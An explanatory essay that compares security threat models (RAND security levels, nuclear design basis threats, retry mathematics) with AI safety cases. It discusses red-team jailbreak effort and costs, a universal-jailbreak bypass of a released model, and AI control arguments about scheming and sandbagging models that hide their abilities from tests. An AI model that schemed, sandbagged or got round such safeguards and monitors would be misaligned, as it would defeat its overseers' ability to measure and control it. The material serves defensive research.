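SP 800-30, the risk-assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (successor to the agency that adopted DES), has separate five-step scales for an attacker's capability, intent and targeting (how deliberately the attacker has singled out this victim). An organisation using the guide then estimates how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. A very capable attacker with little interest stays in the calculation at a low likelihood, so the method resembles expected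 loss and needs no fixed cutoff for which attackers to consider. Like expected loss, it has difficulty with unprecedented attacks.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) groups the attackers who might steal an AI model into five numbered "operational capacities." It also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should probably stop attackers in the group with the same number.

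| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
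| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the strongest states |

Level 3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money but already have access. RAND puts them with the criminal groups because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

At SL1, a company relies mostly on ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication. At SL2, it keeps the weights only on servers and never on employees' own devices. SL3 requires staff to use the weights through software that makes them hard to copy, and adds a second, independent layer of security. At SL4, the company isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

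The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are large. RAND expects them to take up terabytes. Copying one terabyte takes about 12 days if the hardware lets out a million bytes a second, and about three years at 10,000 bytes a second. The limit slows a thief down rather than stopping the theft, but because the hardware enforces it, cleverer software can't speed up the copying.

For SL5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with links that physically carry data in only one direction. The operator has to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

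RAND set these levels through expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people and compiled 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to military takeover. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. The researchers then generally put a defence in the lowest level at which the corresponding attack scored above 1. The experts agreed much more about the first three attackers than about the top two. Several said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so published cases would make such attacks look rarer than they are.

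The state attackers in RAND's table already have extensive infrastructure before they spend any of the stated budget, so the budgets are not the price of stealing a model. An analyst might say that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one pays much less to use it again, as with Diffie and Hellman's machine.

AI makes it harder to tell from the table which attackers belong at each level. RAND defines each level as an operation comparable to a certain number of skilled people, so the definition still applies if software does some of their work, but the list of typical attackers may not. A hobbyist whose AI agents did the work of ten professionals for several months would belong at Level 3 even if he spent only $5,000. A company that had chosen SL2 because criminal syndicates weren't interested in it would need to reconsider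 the threat from hobbyists.

### When the secret fits in a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's levels to algorithmic insights rather than model weights. These insights are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better, such as a more efficient way to train them. The five attackers are the same, but the defences change because an insight can be very small. A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of weights for three years does not stop an employee from explaining an idea in conversation.

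The report lists 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights. These six include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of an employee in conversation. Experts consulted for the report judged several methods feasible even for the amateur at Level 1, because they exploit careless people more than weak technology. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. At the top two levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures would probably need government help, according to the report.

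A stolen insight is also less immediately useful than stolen weights. Using it takes computers, data and engineers, so a gang that could profit from a stolen model might have to sell the insight to somebody better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let a company choose different levels for its two kinds of secret, for example SL4 for weights and the equivalent of SL2 for insights. They describe what a company would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, but they don't recommend a level for either kind of secret.

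### Who is in scope

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to answer the question that RAND leaves open. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code must write down a "Security Goal" naming the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take into account how capable the company's models are and will probably become.

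The code's requirement doesn't name foreign intelligence services. They would come under "other expected threat actors", so the developer decides whether to expect them. However, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office how its security measures meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. This makes its choice of which attackers to plan for easier to challenge, because an official can ask whether those conditions have arisen.

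Developers had already decided which attackers to plan for. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy for that class of model covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and insiders with privileged access to the systems that handle the weights. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale and recommended about SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

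Anthropic left out the best-resourced states on the grounds that the model should not add much to their ability to do harm. This reason concerns the harm that follows a successful theft, not the likelihood of an attack or the expense of stopping one, so it can be sound even if a state is certain to try. But it weakens as models improve, and it doesn't cover a state that passes the weights to somebody else.

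### Assuming that the attacker gets in

All of these lines depend on an estimate of what attackers can do. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory avoids much of that estimation in its method for protecting power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The method, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, assumes that a determined attacker will get into the network. Engineers begin with the outcomes the operator could not tolerate, work out how an intruder could cause them, and change the plant so that digital commands can no longer cause them.

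Suppose a computer controls the pump that adds a chemical to a town's drinking water. If the pump can deliver a hundred times the normal dose, the town's safety depends on keeping attackers out of the computer. If engineers replace it with a pump that can deliver at most one and a half times the normal dose, no intruder can exceed that limit, and the town can check whether that dose would hurt anyone without knowing who the intruder is.

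In worst-case terms, the engineers set h, the most harm they will accept, and then let class A include everyone who attacks through the network. A superintelligence could not make the smaller pump deliver more by sending it commands, although it might persuade an employee to reinstall the old one. The argument therefore holds however skilled the attacker is, but only for attacks through the network. People who work in security thus already use the kind of worst-case reasoning that AI-risk writers recommend, usually where a physical limit makes it practical.

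Micah Steffenson, a manager at the laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that redesign is becoming a better investment than network defense. He was responding to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that finds software flaws. Operators who defend a network have to keep paying for more tools and analysts as attackers improve, whereas they pay for a redesign once. He still wants them to defend their networks, and he doesn't propose disconnecting everything. He gives no figures for the comparison, which must vary a great deal between a pump and a national grid.

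The method also depends on which outcomes engineers list as intolerable. Engineers who think only about overdoses may fit a smaller pump and overlook an attacker who switches it off, leaving the water untreated. The method is hard to apply to model weights, because the harm comes from having a copy, and nothing like a smaller pump limits what a thief does with it. A developer could do something similar by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a stolen model would be less useful to a thief.

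### Credible accidents and calculated ones

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about which disasters a design must withstand. In the 1950s and 1960s, a company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to analyse its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts found believable, and show that people nearby would not receive more than a set dose of radiation. For a water-cooled reactor, this accident was usually a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. The company did not have to design for accidents that experts considered incredible, such as a burst in the steel vessel around the core.

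Planning only for "credible" accidents depends on separating them from incredible ones, and in 1967 the British safety expert F. R. Farmer objected that there was no logical way to do this. He proposed estimating the probability of a whole range of accidents, and tolerating a large release of radiation only if it was correspondingly rare.

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the probability of reactor accidents in detail. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the team, which traced sequences of failures, such as a pipe that leaks and a pump that then fails to start, and combined their probabilities. They put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year, so a country with 100 reactors could expect a meltdown about every 200 years. They expected most meltdowns to kill few people.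 According to the summary, the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would quickly kill 1,000 people was about one in a million a year, roughly the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

Critics doubted that anyone could know such small numbers. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. One difficulty was that a single cause can make several systems fail together. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around cables, and the fire disabled all the emergency core-cooling systems of one reactor. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would have made this look practically impossible.

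In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The leak was much smaller than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than large breaks did. Although the team's probabilities were a poor measure of the total risk, they helped identify where it came from. Regulators later used such calculations alongside the fixed set of accidents that every plant must withstand.

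That is an encouraging precedent for RAND's ratings and the Common Criteria's points, which may rank attacks usefully even if nobody can convert a score of 21 into dollars or a probability. But the precedent is limited because the *Reactor Safety Study* left out sabotage. Lewis's group agreed with that omission because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

### The design basis threat

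For sabotage, the Commission went back to a fixed worst case. Its "design basis threat" describes the attackers whom every nuclear plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes cyberattacks and assaults by well-trained people who are willing to kill and die. They carry automatic weapons, may use vehicle bombs and may have help from an employee. The number of attackers and other details are secret. Within these limits, the attackers can use any plan, and the Commission stages mock assaults on plants to test the guards.

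This is a worst-case argument with a limit on the attacker's capability. Surprisingly, the Commission justified that limit by what the defenders could do, describing the threat as the largest that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to resist. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Commission had revised the threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It reported that the Commission had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The office said this created the appearance that the Commission had been guided by what companies thought they could feasibly defend against rather than by an assessment of what terrorists might bring.

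It can be reasonable to limit which attacks a company must defend against, as long as nobody mistakes that for a limit on what attackers can do. A 1967 rule exempts nuclear plant owners from defending against enemies of the United States, because the armed forces do that. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also decided not to require plants to fend off a hijacked airliner, and relied on the government's aviation security instead. Two years later, it still required the designers of new reactors to show that after such a crash the core would stay cooled or the containment building would stay intact.

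An AI company that leaves foreign states out of its plans may lack the backups that a nuclear power station has. An army can deter an attack on the station, but it is less obvious who would stop a foreign agency from quietly copying a file. The company also has no equivalent of a containment building, because it cannot recall or switch off a stolen copy of the weights. If no government takes over where the company's defences end, a company that stops at SL3 accepts that a capable state can probably take the model. Whether it should stop there depends on how much harm the state could do with the model, and the company has to judge that again for every more capable model it trains.

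## Repeated attempts and the price of being caught

Security levels such as RAND's describe what an attacker needs to succeed. They do not cover what happens to an attacker who fails, which is where the two experts who looked at a defence that stops 93 attacks in 100 disagree.

The figure comes from an experiment in *Ctrl-Z*, a 2025 study of defences against AI agents that misbehave. The best method cut the success rate of attacks from 58% to 7% and made a well-behaved agent perform 5% worse.

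### Free retries

Willison calls 99% a failing grade because, if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker will find that attack. He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that recommended AI engineers copy the Victorians, who built everything stronger than necessary because they could not trust their iron. Willison agrees that AI systems are similarly unpredictable, but he doesn't think a safety margin is the right answer when someone is searching for the weak spot.

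If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Attacks stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7% | 52% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence becomes ten times better, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is little extra work if a program makes them automatically. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made thousands of automated attempts after a chatbot refused them. The chatbot eventually gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture.

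A limit on retries can make a very weak defence effective. A four-digit bank card PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with unlimited guesses would eventually find it. But if the cash machine blocks the card after three wrong guesses, the thief has only a 3 in 10,000 chance.

### When a failure ends the attack

Max Nadeau, who works on funding for AI safety research, said that whether the 93% in *Ctrl-Z* means anything depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly. A commenter quoted him in a 2025 LessWrong discussion. Willison assumes they can, which makes 93% useless. Redwood's researchers assume that a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. Nadeau thinks their assumption is the right way to model many security problems, including dishonest employees.

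Suppose a bank clerk has a 7% chance of getting away with a forged transfer. If the bank notices every failed attempt, fires the clerk and calls the police, he can't try again, so his overall chance of success stays at 7%. He also has a salary and a clean record to lose, so by the break-even condition for attacks, he may not try at all.

The web expert is therefore right about attackers who can retry freely, and her colleague about attackers who can't. Most real defenders are somewhere in between, because they notice some failures and miss others. Let d be the chance that the defender notices a failed attempt and stops the attacker for good. Each attempt then has three possible results: it succeeds, with probability p; it ends the attack, with probability (1 − p)d; or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Someone who keeps going until the attack succeeds or the defender stops it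 will succeed with probability

**p / (p + (1 − p)d)**

| Failures that end the attack | Success if each attempt has a 7% chance | Success if each attempt has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7% | 1% |
| Half | 13% | 2% |
| One in 10 | 43% | 9% |
| One in 100 | 88% | 50% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

A defence that stops 93% of attempts and catches the attacker in half of those is much better than one that stops 99% and catches the attacker in one in a hundred of those. If the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, it beats the first defence 13% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Someone who compared only the share of attempts stopped would choose the worse defence.

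### Alarms that nobody answers

An alarm affects d only if somebody acts on it. If a monitor detects 90% of failed attempts but staff follow up only one alarm in ten, then d is 9%, and an attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt has a 46% chance of eventually succeeding.

Staff often have good reason to ignore alarms, because most are false. Suppose that a chatbot has a million users, that 100 of them are attackers, and that its filter wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the company banned everyone at the first flag, it would lose about 10,000 innocent users to stop at most 100 attackers. It will probably wait for several flags before banning anyone, and each additional flag it requires lets an attacker try again without being banned.

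A milder response makes false alarms less harmful. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A biologist flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps her account, so the company can act sooner. A real attacker's next attempt is harder because the model refuses more of their requests.

### Attempts that are not independent

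The retry table is calculated as if attempts were independent, but real attempts may not be, which can help or hurt the attacker. For example, the seven attacks that got past the defence might work every time. Someone who tries all 100 attacks in random order, without repeats, then has a 53% chance of finding one of the seven within ten attempts and is certain to find one by the 94th. After finding one, the attacker can succeed every time and tell other people how.

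Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, like the one who timed how long a program took to reject each password. The chance of success then rises with every attempt. At the other extreme, all the attempts may depend on the same flaw. If there is a 7% chance that the flaw exists and the attacker knows no other way in, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

Catching one attacker does not stop the others. A thief who gets three guesses at the PIN of each of 1,000 stolen bank cards has a 26% chance of guessing at least one correctly. If ten people each make a single attempt with a 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%, even if the defender catches everyone who fails. The same goes for ten copies of an AI agent that all act at once. A developer who can shut down every copy after the first alarm can reduce this risk, provided that the other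 copies have not acted yet.

### A safety case built on effort

A public chatbot is somewhere between the clerk's bank and an unguarded login page, because a user loses only a few seconds to a refusal but may lose the account after a series of suspicious requests. To argue that this deterrent is enough, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give an attacker meaningful help. Once that is no longer true, the developer needs a control case, which relies on the safeguards.

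*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument doesn't cover experts or governments, so the developer has to show separately, by testing the model's capabilities, that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices.

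The evidence comes from a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need to ask. The red team tries to get the system to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour of work. Members earn a bonus for success, own no shares in the company, and can use anything a novice could use, including methods for sale on black markets.

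Clymer and colleagues count an account ban as the time an attacker would need to get a new account. Real bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer tells the testers when they would have been banned, lets them continue, and adds that time to their total. A separate red team measures the time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

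The next step is to find out whether the extra time would put people off. The expected harm in a year is

**aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

where a is the number of attempts, D is the harm if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds, and f(t) describes how the time that people are willing to spend is distributed. Safeguards affect only p(t). If r requests would normally take r/Q days, because an attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting round the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

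**p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates the assistant's contribution to risk as the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

As a simplified example, suppose 20 novices a year try to write a destructive computer virus, and everyone who keeps at it long enough succeeds. Writing the virus takes 200 days without AI, or 60 days and 100 requests with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards that add half a day per request raise the 60 days to 110.

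| | Days needed | Novices who persist | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 5% | 1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 50% | 10 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 110 | 20% | 4 |

The unprotected assistant adds nine successful attacks a year and the safeguarded one adds three. If each attack does $10 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the added harm from $90 million to $30 million a year. The developer may release the assistant only if $30 million is below a limit it set beforehand. The safeguards don't need to be unbreakable, and in the example they fail 100 times for every novice who finishes.

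The weak point is the assumption that each request takes the attacker half a day. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, and an attacker needs to find it only once. If that takes a day, a 60-day project lasts 61 days instead of 110, and the safeguards barely slow the attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer retrain its filters every 24 hours on any jailbreak it has discovered. If a new jailbreak took seven hours to find and lasted one day, the same project would need 420 hours of searching instead of seven. This works only if the developer notices each jailbreak and the retrained filters also block small variations on it.

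Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to finish their projects, so a developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be safe. The one-month figure is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and the three-month figure comes from example settings. They also assume that news of the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days or a few requests, and they leave that case unsolved.

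### What the testers' hours show

The most systematic figures on effort are in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which reports that AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one in a model released in 2024, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later, in 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

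That is about a 40-fold increase, but the expert used an already public flaw against the earlier model and had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore leaves out the time somebody else had spent finding the public flaw.

The effort also depends heavily on what the attacker wants and whose model it is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the AISI red team he leads took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric". He attributes the improvement to companies' spending on safeguards, since greater capability alone does not make models much harder to break.

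The figures from 2026 are also hard to compare. In May, The Star reported that AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict safeguards on hacking. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that AISI got answers to single questions within a few hours and extended this to several linked actions in about two days, but never got the model to complete a long attack. AISI warned that these times did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because the testing period was short and its methods were new.

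Prices may be easier to interpret than hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to break four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than about $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and only $24 in Grok's weakest subject. Someone looking for help with an attack would naturally start with Grok. Although $14,000 is a lot for a novice, it is less than half of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give the novice in their argument, so price alone does not put even the strongest models out of reach.

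### When a method gets out

Once a jailbreak is public, the next attacker can reuse it with almost no effort. This is the most serious objection to a safety case based on the effort an attack requires. It is also why testing before release is not enough, since far more people can search for flaws once a model is on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* refers to thousands of hours of testing in total and to hundreds of millions of customers. If one in 100,000 of 200 million customers spent three hours trying to break the model, that would add another 6,000 hours.

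Clymer and colleagues accept this, and have the red team keep working for as long as the model is on sale, searching social media and black markets for new methods as attackers would. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks and buys any black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford. But someone who finds a jailbreak and uses it quietly won't post it, sell it or claim the reward, so the developer then depends on its own monitoring.

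Anthropic's draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is separates finding a technique from using it. One score covers how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and another covers how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that took months to find but works on the first try would score low on the first and high on the second. Publishing it would raise the first score. Two more scores cover how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it works for.

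If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its rating is zero whatever the other scores are. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Like the subtraction at the end of Clymer and colleagues' calculation, the scale measures the harm that a success would add.

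### The people who did not take the test

A red team's results show only what its own members could do. If 20 testers all fail, up to 14% of equally skilled people could still succeed, at the usual 95% confidence level, and someone outside the team may be more skilled than any of them.

Weak tests can also make a defence look much better than it is. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison discusses researchers who attacked a series of published defences with methods tailored to each one. The defences' inventors had mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Willison does not expect reliable defences soon.

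Developers can reply that their testers have advantages that a real attacker lacks. OpenAI gave AISI its internal rules on biological misuse, a view of its safety monitor's reasoning, and versions of its models with some restrictions removed. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests. An outsider without this help should need longer. This is a good reply for the typical novice, and Clymer and colleagues require no more than that, since they ask only that testers be more competent on average than individual attackers. The reply is weaker for the most talented outsider, who may then publish the method for novices to use.

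### One bypass in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because of a single reported bypass. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to check its users' nationality, which it could not do, so it suspended the model for everyone.

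Anthropic replied that it had never promised perfect resistance. It had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to shut down successful attacks quickly. It argued that judging models by whether anyone could find a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass had added little or nothing to what attackers could already do. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and a harmless bypass can still reveal gaps in the filters. But if the assessment is right, the bypass added almost no harm, however easy it was to find.

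The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That is still a failing grade by Willison's standard. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success and attackers could retry without penalty, 100 attempts would give them a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests.

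A safeguard that eventually fails can still be worth having if it delays attackers while defenders prepare. UK AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. Once an open model reaches similar ability, an attacker can download it, cheaply remove its refusals, and try as often as they like without risking an account ban.

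## AI control: assumed hostility, measured capability

An AI agent that works inside a company has no customer account to lose. The company can shut it down, but nobody knows whether that prospect would deter it, so an argument for its safety can't rest on what it would lose if an attack failed. AI control researchers instead assume that the agent wants to do harm and ask whether it can.

AI control combines elements of both kinds of argument. Class A in the worst-case argument now contains versions of a single model, one for each possible aim, and each version may follow any plan it can think of. But each has only the model's actual skill, which developers have to measure, much as a security engineer estimates what a burglar can do. The conclusion therefore does not extend to a more capable AI.

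### The cost of assuming hostility

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give a formula that shows what the assumption does. Scheming means that an AI covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. The risk from it is the product of three factors:

**P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)**

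Suppose the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 2%. Multiplied together, they give a risk of 0.1%, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Someone who assumes hostility replaces the 10% with 100%, which raises the risk to 1%. To get back to 0.1%, the developers have to cut the third probability from 2% to 0.2%.

In return, they no longer need to know the middle factor. Balesni and colleagues think the science of showing that an AI has good aims is too immature to support a safety case.

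As with misuse, developers can argue that the last factor is low because the model could not cause the harm even on unmonitored computers (inability), or because the restrictions and monitoring around it would prevent the harm (control).

### What security engineers assume about intent

In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues call their worst-case assumptions "in line with standard practice in cybersecurity", although they do not expect models to be maximally adversarial. The standards of security engineering only partly support that description. Cryptographers and Common Criteria laboratories ignore motive when they judge an attack, but a product's maker considers it when choosing which attackers to plan for, and motive is a factor in both SP 800-30 and IEC 62443.

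The closest human counterpart to an AI agent is a dishonest employee. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's guidance on dishonest insiders treats capability, opportunity and motivation as all necessary for harmful behaviour. Security teams also plan from experience, using resources such as MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods that draws on real-world observations (Shah and Flynn, *Securing the future of AI agents*, 2026). They therefore ordinarily assume the worst about an attacker's strategy, but not about everyone's intent.

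A better reason to treat an AI differently from an employee is that copies of a model may all be hostile at once. Suppose one in 1,000 of a company's 10,000 employees is dishonest. If the company requires two people to approve each payment, the chance that a random pair are both dishonest is about one in a million. Now suppose the company runs 10,000 copies of a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of being hostile. The expected number of hostile workers is ten, the same as the number of dishonest employees, but if the copies share the same aims, either none of them is hostile or all of them are. If all of them are, approval by another copy adds no protection. The company also has no long experience of theft by AI models from which to estimate the one in 1,000.

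### Four premises

The argument that a hostile model is safe to use has four premises: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, tests would reveal the ability if the model had it, the setting stays as described, and developers redo the argument as models improve.

To support the first, a red team lists ways of causing the harm and chooses simpler tasks that a model would have to master beforehand, which Clymer and colleagues call proxy tasks. Failing these tasks rules out only the ways that depend on them. An apprentice printer who can't engrave a simple picture can't engrave a plate for forging banknotes, but he might be able to forge them with a good colour photocopier. Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for ensuring that a list of dangerous abilities is complete. The red team also has to be about as good at finding ways of causing harm as the model it is testing,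 which becomes harder as models improve.

The second premise is hard to establish because a model can fail a test that it is able to pass. The testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The main proposal against sandbagging is to train the model further on examples of the task done well, which should make its ability hard to hide. But the examples must be at least as good as the model's best work and closely resemble the test. Balesni and colleagues doubt that developers can make the examples similar enough for tasks with many steps.

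Testing can miss rare successes even when the model is honest. If a model can do something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, testers who let it try 100 times have about a 90% chance of seeing no success. If it then makes 10,000 attempts in use, and nobody stops it after a failure, it will almost certainly succeed at least once.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model can do, and that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst case. In one of its examples, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 missed a model's excessive eagerness to please, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. A control argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do. Developers have to infer that limit from tests that supply only lower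 limits, so the argument can be no stronger than their case that the tests came close to the model's best performance.

The third premise covers everything around the model. A model that fails a task on its own may manage it with internet access, a longer memory or better software. The weights also have to stay secure, because someone who steals or alters them can remove the restrictions that the argument relies on.

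A safety case that holds on the first day may not hold for long. Clymer and colleagues therefore make each one valid for a fixed period, after which regulators would have to reassess it, as they do with certificates in other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life.

### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. First, an AI would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm. Situational awareness here means that the AI knows what kind of system it is and how people run and oversee it, and can use that knowledge. Second, tests on proxy tasks indicated that the model lacked at least one of these two abilities. If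 both claims are right, the conclusion holds whatever the model's goals are.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments that requires every credible doubt to be answered. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid simply adopting the others' opinions. They then mapped ways the model could cause harm, checked the logic and the cited evidence, and wrote three opposing cases. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the original authors' interest in confirming their own work.

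The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and for being unusually explicit about its weak points. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make a deployment decision or meant it as research, but they held it to the standard of a deployment decision. Some of the gaps they found would matter much less in a research paper.

Several definitions were incomplete. DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant use at DeepMind or anywhere in Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users. A worst-case claim without a value for h or a description of the setting is hard to test.

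The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody at either company had to hide anything. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure refutes any claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. The incidents are weaker evidence about how often a saboteur would succeed, because both were accidents and a saboteur could not count on the usual checks failing.

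The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging either.

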